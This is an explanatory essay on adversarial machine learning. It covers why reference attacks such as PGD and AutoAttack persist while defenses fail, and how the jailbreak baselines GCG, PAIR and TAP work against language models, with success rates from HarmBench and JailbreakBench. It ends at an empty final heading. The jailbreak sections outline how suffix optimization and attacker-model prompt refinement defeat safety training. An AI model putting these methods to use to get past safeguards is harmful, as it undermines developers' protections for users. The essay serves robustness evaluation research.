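# Why a few attacks become lasting reference standards while most proposed defenses fail

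## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the terms of a robustness claim

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. It began in the mid-2000s, when researchers found that small changes to the text of a spam message could get it past a filter (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). Since 2014 most of the work has been on neural networks, at first image classifiers and lately the large language models behind chatbots.

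Researchers still run a handful of attack methods from 2014 to 2018, known as reference attacks, as a minimum test of new models and defenses. One of them, projected gradient descent, dates from 2017, and Tekeste and colleagues still describe it as a reference point for attacks that use a model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest). By contrast, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show most proposed defenses to be incorrect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defenses for language models and broke every one, "either fully or substantially". Most of the 12 had been published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team built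 these attacks by tuning existing search techniques to each defense.

Old, simple attacks keep working, while new, elaborate defenses keep failing. A surprising amount of the disagreement in this field is about what a defense's designers are claiming, so it helps to clarify that before asking why this happens.

### Who attacks whom

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who altered photographs by amounts too small to notice and got a leading image classifier of the day to label a whole column of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), files adversarial examples under evasion: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes only what goes into it. (Tampering with the training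 data is a different attack, poisoning.)

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and that makes the model act against its user's intent. The two can look alike, but they have different victims. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by whether the attacker is a malicious user or a malicious third party. A jailbreaker works against the developer and doesn't need to be stealthy. Someone who plants a prompt injection works against an honest user, who may lose private data or files. That attacker may have to hide the text and usually controls only part of what the model reads.

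### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what resources the attacker may use. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues treats it as part of the defense, because without one there is no way to decide which experimental results would refute the defense.

The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless ones flagged as malicious. What the attacker may change also depends on the task. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount, whereas a malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also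 lists limits on the attacker's resources, namely the number of queries, computing power and time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set the computing limit high because they think a defense that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors offers no real security, even if most attackers would never bother.

The attacker's knowledge is the part that causes the most trouble. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Some black-box interfaces return the model's numerical score for each possible answer, while others return only the answer. Gray-box access means partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the weights.

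Researchers generally test defenses in the white-box setting, even when real attackers would have less access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives one reason, which is that the strongest attacks yield the most accurate measurement. The other reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The principle still allows a defense to draw fresh random numbers for every input and keep them secret, like a cipher's key. But a defense may not rely on adding one fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

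### The image problem in numbers

For images all this condenses into one line. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change *d* that solves:

maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), subject to |*dᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each color value change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. (Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.) Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep to an ε limit. The 2019 guide calls this rule "highly limited" but defends it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules too.

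Why should such tiny changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 8/255, about 0.031. The attacker reads off the sign of each weight and moves the matching value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. One such move adds about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 of them push the same way:

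8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin decide each direction instead. The pushes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and the typical size of what remains (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values:

8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

With the same budget per pixel, random noise has an effect 55 times smaller than the coordinated change. If the label flips once the score has moved by 0.5, the coordinated change flips it easily, while random noise would do so only if its effect were almost 29 standard deviations from the mean.

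Real classifiers behave similarly. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. This is why ordinary testing reveals so little about attacks. The 2019 guide gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't search at random.

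The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear whether it explains what causes adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the idea that they arise because many small changes add up in high dimensions, and attributes them to a decision boundary that runs too close to the data, whatever the number of pixels. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from the problem. Szegedy and colleagues' own figures also support these doubts. Their linear digit classifiers all took 784 pixels as input, but the one with the heaviest penalty on large weights took more than twice as much distortion to defeat as the one with the lightest (though it also made far more mistakes on clean digits), so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. The example still shows that a directed search and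 a random one are very different tests, which is its only purpose here.

### Two scores and what they leave out

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 4,500 of those, its robust accuracy against that attack is 50%. Attack success rate, the usual score for language models, is the share of attempted targets on which an attack achieves its goal.

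For attacks on images, a program can check whether each one succeeded by comparing two labels. For jailbreaks, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition. The judge is often another language model. Some judges count anything short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless. A defense could also use the same judge to filter its own output, and it would then score as perfectly safe because it would already have blocked every answer the judge considers harmful. Carlini and colleagues used a cruder method in their 2023 experiments, searching the output for listed words, and it scored as toxic a reply that opened with an insult and immediately said it was a joke.

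An attack's success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty independent tries, so its success rate could accurately be reported as either 5% or 92%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find that published comparisons often mix such quantities, and liken the practice to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Larger samples don't fix this mismatch. Rates also can't be compared across different attackers or goals. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots, where one attack may aim at a specific dangerous action and another only at making the task fail. Nasr and colleagues similarly warn that their own 12 results come from different benchmarks and can't be used to rank the defenses.

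### Why a failed attack proves little

Both scores have a deeper problem, which would remain even if every judge were perfect: an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. If an attack leaves a model with 7,000 correct answers out of 10,000, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 70%. It could be lower, because a better search might find a damaging change to any of the 7,000 inputs the model still answers correctly.

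Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues stated this formally in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). The true adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the worst loss anywhere within ε of each input. The measured risk is the average loss at the points that a particular attack finds, so it can fall short of the true risk but never exceed it. A good score may therefore reflect a strong defense or a weak attack. Ordinary test error has no such bias and becomes more accurate with more test data, but only a better attack can bring the measured risk closer to the true risk.

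Their retests show how misleading the scores can be. On one standard set of small images, a defense called PixelDefend had 75% robust accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that are continually recomputed against it. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while that of adversarial training barely changed.

The same ambiguity arose with language models. In 2023, the best text attacks of the time got Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, to produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. The attacks might have failed because Vicuna was robust or because they were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues searched by brute force for inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a rare output. Knowing that solutions existed, they then tested whether the attacks could find one. The better attack solved 11% of these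 tests, and still only 31% when it could manipulate ten times as much text. An attack that misses most of the known solutions can't show that a model has none, so the low success rate on Vicuna was no evidence that it was safe. Text attacks have improved since, but this is still a good way to test them.

Establishing a lower bound on a model's robustness requires a proof. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output. Without a certificate, the best substitute is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works.

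### When a defense counts as broken

A defense is broken if someone has shown that its claimed robustness is false or greatly overstated under its own threat model. This definition gives awkward results in some cases.

Suppose a defense's designers report 90% robust accuracy on images, and a later attack that stays within all their stated limits reduces it to 60%. The defense is broken by the definition, because the designers' claim was wrong. It may still be well worth having, since an undefended network can drop to the level of random guessing under attack, and 60% might be the best result anyone has achieved. A count of broken defenses therefore doesn't distinguish those that were weakened from those that failed completely, unless it also gives the accuracy figures before and after the later attacks.

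The word "greatly" also matters, because every measured figure is an upper bound and some later attack will nearly always lower it slightly. If any drop counted, adversarial training would count as broken, just as PixelDefend does. There is no agreed threshold, but a fall from 75% to under 10% is large enough by any sensible standard, a fall of one or two percentage points is too small, and cases in between call for judgment.

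An attack from outside the threat model does not refute a robustness claim. For example, designers might promise robustness to changes below a certain total size, measured as straight-line distance, and an attacker might defeat the model with changes that respect a per-pixel limit but exceed that total. The 2019 guide calls such a result useful, because it shows that the defense may be of little practical value, but says that it "is not a break of the defense". Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one defense, the High-level Guided Denoiser, from 75% to 0% by attacking the defended model directly. In the same paper, they credit it with progress against attackers who have no access to the model. The 0% result is a break only if the defense's claim covered attackers who do have access.

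This rule is fair to designers, but it also lets them avoid refutation by promising very little. The extreme case is a defense that works only against attackers who don't know it exists. The guide finds no justification for studying such attackers, and it seems right to treat the claim as unbroken but empty. Jailbreak defenses tend to have the opposite problem. As Rando and colleagues observe, researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the question was. Nearly every prompt that works therefore counts against the defense. The exceptions are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied, and there is no settled rule for which cases count as trivial.

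## Which image attacks became reference methods

An attack becomes a reference method through how other researchers use it after publication, and stronger attacks may exist. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that the field's accepted baselines were converging on a small and largely fixed set.

A reference attack is very useful as a minimum test, because if a method that anyone can download breaks a defense, nobody needs to design a cleverer one. People also treat a good score against the standard attack as proof that a defense works, but no attack can prove this, however famous, because an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. The inventors of these attacks have mostly presented them as minimum tests. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked designers to "at least check" a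 new defense against their attacks before trusting it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call their method a minimal test and say it is not the ultimate attack.

### From one gradient step to many

The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues solved a new optimization problem for every image, several times over, which made it too slow to run inside training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

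*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The method uses only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. This is the coordinated push from the linear example above, with the gradient in place of the weights. No other change within the limit raises the loss of a linear classifier more. When applied to a neural network, the method assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line to the edge of the allowed region.

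FGSM often works against undefended networks. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits that FGSM had altered. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, recomputed as training went on, the figure fell to 17.9%. But FGSM's single step is poorly suited to producing a specific wrong label. When Carlini and Wagner tried to make a large photo classifier choose a randomly selected wrong label, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time, even with no restriction on ε. An iterative version from Kurakin and colleagues, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, succeeded 99% of the time.

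Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this iterative method its lasting form, projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within ε of the image and then repeats one update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The search computes a new gradient at each point, so it can change direction as the slope of the loss changes. Starting from a random point makes repeated runs less likely to all get stuck at the same poor solution.

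Mądry and colleagues showed the difference on a network they had hardened by adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same gray square, so no classifier could keep 70% accuracy against every attack of that size.

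Mądry and colleagues hoped PGD could be more than a minimum test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at points far apart but with almost the same loss, and there were no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and concluded that a network trained to resist PGD would resist every approach then in use.

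The claim has held up well for their own network. When Croce and Hein ran much more elaborate attacks on it three years later, its accuracy fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. But the claim failed as a general rule for judging defenses. Against one defense from 2020, an improved PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while essentially the same search with a different loss left it at 0.5%.

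### What the search should maximize

Carlini and Wagner identified this problem in 2016, a year before the PGD paper. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* the model assigns to the correct class.

If an image gets logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, *p* is about 0.87. Multiplying every logit the model produces by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the model gives the same answer to every image and is exactly as easy to fool as before. But *p* now falls short of 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks along with that shortfall and becomes too small for a 32-bit number to hold, so the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

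Carlini and Wagner avoided the conversion to probabilities and worked with the logits directly. In the form that PGD uses, their loss is:

*L* = (highest logit of any wrong class) − (logit of the correct class)

In the example, this loss is −2 before the scaling and −200 after it, and in both cases its gradient points toward the nearest competing class. The loss becomes positive exactly when the label flips, so maximizing it works directly toward the attacker's goal. Their original attack used a version aimed at a chosen wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They picked this loss after comparing seven candidates. On handwritten digits, attacks with cross-entropy needed changes about a quarter larger than attacks with this loss.

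The scaling example is close to a real case. Defensive distillation, a prominent defense at the time, inflated the logits as a side effect. On one network, their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The defense had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner add that the older attack by Szegedy and colleagues also no longer fails on distilled networks when it uses the new loss. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the loss rather than the rest of the attack.

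That procedure was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks of the same kind. Perhaps for this reason, the loss has been used more widely than the full attack. Mądry and colleagues already used the Carlini–Wagner loss inside PGD to test their networks. On their network, which had no inflated logits to get around, it gave almost the same result as cross-entropy (46.8% against 45.8%).

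### AutoAttack and its re-evaluation of published defenses

By 2020 good attacks were available, but a careful evaluator still had to choose among them and set their parameters. PGD's results, for example, depend heavily on the step size, so a designer who picks a bad one, by mistake or on purpose, makes the defense look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein wanted a test that left the evaluator nothing to choose.

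Their Auto-PGD begins with large steps and keeps checking its own progress. When too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The user decides only how many steps to allow. They also changed the loss again, since an extreme enough scaling could in principle still upset the Carlini–Wagner version. Their difference-of-logits ratio is:

*L* = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

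For logits of 5, 3 and 1 this gives −2/4, or −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100 it gives −200/400, which is −0.5 again.

To show how much each change contributed, Croce and Hein report average robust accuracy over 43 models for every combination of search and loss. In the table below, lower figures mean a stronger attack, and the PGD column uses the fixed step size that performed best most often.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
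|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Logit ratio | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Automatic step sizes alone gain less than a point, while replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, public since 2016, gains more than four. Most of the extra strength had therefore been available for years to anyone who combined the parts well. The new parts added reliability. On individual models, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better.

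AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice, once with cross-entropy loss and once with the ratio loss, and adds two existing attacks that work differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Running all four matters because a single attack can fall well short of the best one on the same model. The largest shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and under 12 for Auto-PGD with the ratio loss.

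Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, on models from 35 published defense papers. They tested 49 models that always give the same output for the same image. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, and the original paper had tested that model with a version of PGD that takes far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models with random components, adapting the attacks to average over the randomness. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

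The size of the drops is more informative than their number. Most adversarially trained models lost only a few points, so their designers had slightly overestimated their robustness, but one digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. Breaking it didn't require studying the defense, so its designers could have found the problem themselves if an off-the-shelf test had existed. This is a strong argument for a standard minimum test, even if AutoAttack isn't the best possible attack.

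### Attacks that faded

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, usually called JSMA, was about as prominent as FGSM in the mid-2010s. It is designed to change as few pixels as possible. At each step it estimates, for every pair of pixels, how much changing both would raise the target class's score and lower the others, then changes the best pair.

JSMA, which searches over pairs of pixels, worked on handwritten digits but changed more pixels than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's tests it changed 56 on average, while their own few-pixel attack changed 16. It couldn't run on large photographs, because a picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colors has so many pairs that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, or nearly 70 billion. Without the search over pairs, the attack mostly failed. Sheatsley and colleagues still counted JSMA among the prevalent attacks in 2022, but AutoAttack,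 which measures changes in other ways, doesn't include it.

Several features may explain why these attacks lasted. FGSM and PGD need only the gradient of a loss, so they apply to any model with a usable gradient, and they have few settings. All of the surviving attacks also have public code. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a library in which FGSM is a single function call with ε as its main setting, and Carlini and Wagner released code for their attacks with their paper.

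JSMA shows that using gradients and being available in CleverHans weren't enough to make an attack a reference method. It had both advantages, and Carlini and Wagner took their copy from CleverHans, but it was slow on large inputs. Speed matters most in adversarial training, which generates new attacks for every batch of training images. FGSM and PGD are fast enough for this. After Mądry and colleagues released networks trained against PGD, those networks became the usual targets for new attacks, and PGD was the obvious comparison in each paper that used them.

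### Strength or convenience

If reference attacks survived because they are the strongest, a wide enough search should find few stronger ones. Sheatsley and colleagues ran such a search by splitting known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of weighting pixels by importance (including no weighting), three ways of measuring the size of a change, four rules for taking steps, and two on-off choices, one of them PGD's random start. Combining these parts in every possible way gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, eight of which were already known.

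No combination was best in every case, because the ranking depended on the data, on whether the model had undergone adversarial training, and on how much the attacker cared about computing time. The study used seven datasets, including malware and network traffic as well as images. On handwritten digits, it ranked attacks by the size of the change needed to push accuracy below 1%, with 192 attacks for each measure of size. Under a per-pixel limit, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss came 17th and PGD came 49th. The Carlini–Wagner attack came 69th among attacks measured by straight-line distance. A modified JSMA came 30th among the few-pixel attacks, a better rank than PGD's, although far fewer of its rivals worked at all.

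Auto-PGD ranked 17th under the per-pixel limit, but the winner's changes were only 8% smaller. By straight-line distance, however, the winner needed only half as much change as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ranking is also sensitive to its cutoff. FAB reduced accuracy faster than almost any other attack, but it ranked as a failure because it never quite got accuracy below 1%.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) tested the code that people actually run. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and the inventors' own releases, and allowed each one 2,000 passes through the model. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack that matched this minimum on every image would score 100%.

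In a 2025 summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues name four attacks that consistently stand out: Auto-PGD and three much less famous methods, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. Under the per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, the reference attacks Auto-PGD and plain PGD scored 97.5% and 93.2%. FGSM scored 62.9% and the Carlini–Wagner attack 62.5%, both among the five worst. The Carlini–Wagner score is a little unfair, because Cinà and colleagues had to cut the attack's usual running time drastically to fit the test's allowance. When the size of the change to the image was measured in other ways, the less famous methods matched or beat Auto-PGD, and PDPGD ran about three times faster on large photographs for nearly the same score.

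The study also complicates the idea that public code helps an attack survive, because implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. One version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on a test where another library's version scored 26%. Neither had a bug, but the weaker version restarted five times by default instead of once and used up its allowance before trying smaller changes. On large photographs, the original code scored 39.1% and a rewrite scored 97%. The two used different default losses, which probably explains the gap. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, including one that made an attack crash unless every image in the batch was already misclassified. A defense tested with a broken or badly configured attack gets a good score, and its designer has no particular reason to doubt it.

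Attacks last more because they are convenient than because they are strong, though they generally need some minimum strength. PGD and Auto-PGD are strong, though probably not the strongest for any given task, and most rivals improve on them too little for researchers to switch. The Carlini–Wagner attack was strong but inconvenient, so researchers reused the useful part in a faster attack. FGSM is an exception because it is too weak for a serious test, yet *Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacking and Safeguarding Image Datasets* (2025) still gives it its own section, a decade after Goodfellow and colleagues published it. It survives because it is easy to explain and requires computing only one gradient. Early publication also helps, and σ-zero, which dates from 2024, has had little time to become widely used.

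### How RobustBench fixed the standard

In 2021, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) turned habit into something closer to a rule by setting up a public leaderboard for image defenses with AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, are among the leaderboard's founders. The leaderboard fixes the attacker's limits in advance. One CIFAR-10 ranking, for example, allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations when the paper appeared.

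The 2021 rules exclude models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models with random components, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. The founders argue that these designs usually make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test judges them reliably. A new entry also needs a public paper describing the method, and its designers must give the organizers the trained model so that the organizers can run the evaluation themselves. The organizers accept scores without the model only temporarily, and mark them as unverified.

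The exclusions are sensible, but they encourage designers to fit their defenses to the test, a drawback the founders acknowledge. A defense that uses randomness can't be ranked, however well it works, until someone invents a reliable standard attack for it. Designers who want a comparable score therefore have a reason to build models that AutoAttack can measure.

The leaderboard also makes AutoAttack hard to displace. Croce and colleagues promise to replace it if another attack without settings consistently beats it on a wide range of models at similar computational cost. That condition is fair but hard to meet. On the network that Mądry and colleagues released, the best and second-best known attacks differed by only 0.03 points, which leaves a new attack almost no room to improve. New attacks also tend to build on AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed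 Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that combines attacks automatically, but the method uses AutoAttack's own components and is tested on RobustBench.

Croce and colleagues treat a good AutoAttack score as provisional. They invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on listed models and show the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved in a separate column. They also made the program warn that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack has less information than those attacks, so it should not beat them. The idea for the warning came from a defense with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for an unusually large share of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and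 accuracy fell to 7.4%.

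## Which jailbreak attacks are still used as baselines

Jailbreak research has no equivalent of AutoAttack. Most researchers instead compare new work with a short list of methods from 2023, and they still used them in papers from the autumn of 2026. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a model's gradients to search for text that defeats its safety training. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) use a second language model to rewrite a request each time the target refuses it.

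### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This makes it harder to search for an attack in text than in an image. PGD can change a pixel slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat, but an attack on text has to swap whole tokens. Gradients predict the effect of small changes, so their predictions for token swaps are often wrong.

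Checking every option is also infeasible. If an attacker may fill ten positions from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations. Even testing every swap of a single token would take 320,000 runs of the model for just one step of the search.

In mid-2023 this looked like a serious obstacle, because Carlini and colleagues had just found that the best text attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist. A month later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented GCG. (Carlini was on that team as well.) The attack leaves the request *q* as it is and adds some text *s*, chosen to make the model as likely as possible to begin complying:

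minimize −log *p*(*t* | *q*, *s*) over all possible *s*

Here *t* is the opening of a compliant answer and *p* is the probability the model assigns to it. The attack targets only the opening because a model that has started to comply usually continues. At each step, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

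Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of GCG closely resemble earlier work. The main difference from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, is that GCG searches for swaps at every position in each step, instead of first picking one position and searching only there. In a test of forcing the chatbot Vicuna to produce exact harmful strings, this small change raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to 88%. Two other search methods never succeeded.

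GCG needs white-box access, but text it found using open models also worked on some closed ones. Reported success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. These results probably did more to make GCG well known than its search procedure did.

### A second model as the attacker

Three months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which needs no gradient. An attacker model drafts a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets back its draft, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. Without a gradient to guide it, the search depends on how well the attacker model can work out from a refusal what to change.

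PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with about 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR could also attack closed models directly, succeeding on 48% of requests to GPT-4. It did badly against the most cautious models of the time, succeeding on 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.

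In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extend the same idea with TAP, which lets the attacker model pursue several lines of revision at once and discard weak drafts before they reach the target. They report success on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) aptly calls PAIR "a general red teaming template". Researchers can change the attacker model, judge or instructions in its loop, so "PAIR" results in two papers may come from attacks of quite different strength. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several versions of PAIR on two models and found that together they succeeded on more requests than the best single version did. A model's score against one version therefore understates what PAIR can do.

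### How two benchmarks fixed the list

GCG was already the usual baseline before any benchmark made it standard. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods that earlier papers compared. Five papers published after GCG compared more than one method, and all five ran GCG. Three of them, including the paper that introduced PAIR, also ran PAIR.

However, the results in those papers could hardly be compared. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in ten papers, and found that changing only the permitted length of the model's answer could change a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench therefore fixed the requests, the answer length and the judge, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. The attacks included GCG, PAIR and TAP, some in several versions. None of the attacks worked well on all 33 models, but each model did poorly against at least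 one of them.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) began with only four attacks: GCG, PAIR, a popular hand-written template from a public website, and an attack that uses random search to improve a carefully refined template. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
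| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refined template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The GCG results for the two GPT models come from text found by running the attack on Vicuna. The 4% on GPT-4 is far below the "up to 84%" reported a year earlier, although the requests and the judge were different.

JailbreakBench took its leaderboard code from RobustBench, and five of RobustBench's eight authors worked on JailbreakBench. RobustBench's central rule was to test every defense with the same standard attack. Chao and colleagues instead standardized the models, the requests and the judge, but left the attack code open because they expected a proper attack to differ from one defense to the next. Even so, the four initial attacks gave later researchers a convenient list to run.

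### Why GCG stayed

GCG is an odd choice of baseline given the evidence in that table, and it is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to run it for one request against a fairly small model. The defense paper *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) cut its GCG test to 50 requests because of the time the attack takes.

Skilled people can often do better, but not with every prompt they write. The popular template beat GCG on Vicuna but failed completely on the other three models, at least partly because OpenAI had probably patched it. The strongest attack in the table combined human work on the template with an automatic search that needs no gradients. People are most useful when they can keep adjusting to the model they are attacking, which a benchmark can't include.

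GCG is easy to reuse because it came with public code, runs without supervision and doesn't require skill at writing prompts. Researchers can also use its loss to tell whether a modified search has improved, even before any jailbreak succeeds. In HarmBench's tests, GCG was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2, which was a good technical reason to include it at the time. Each comparison with GCG then gave later researchers another reason to include it. This history resembles that of PGD, although GCG is slower.

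### What papers run in 2026

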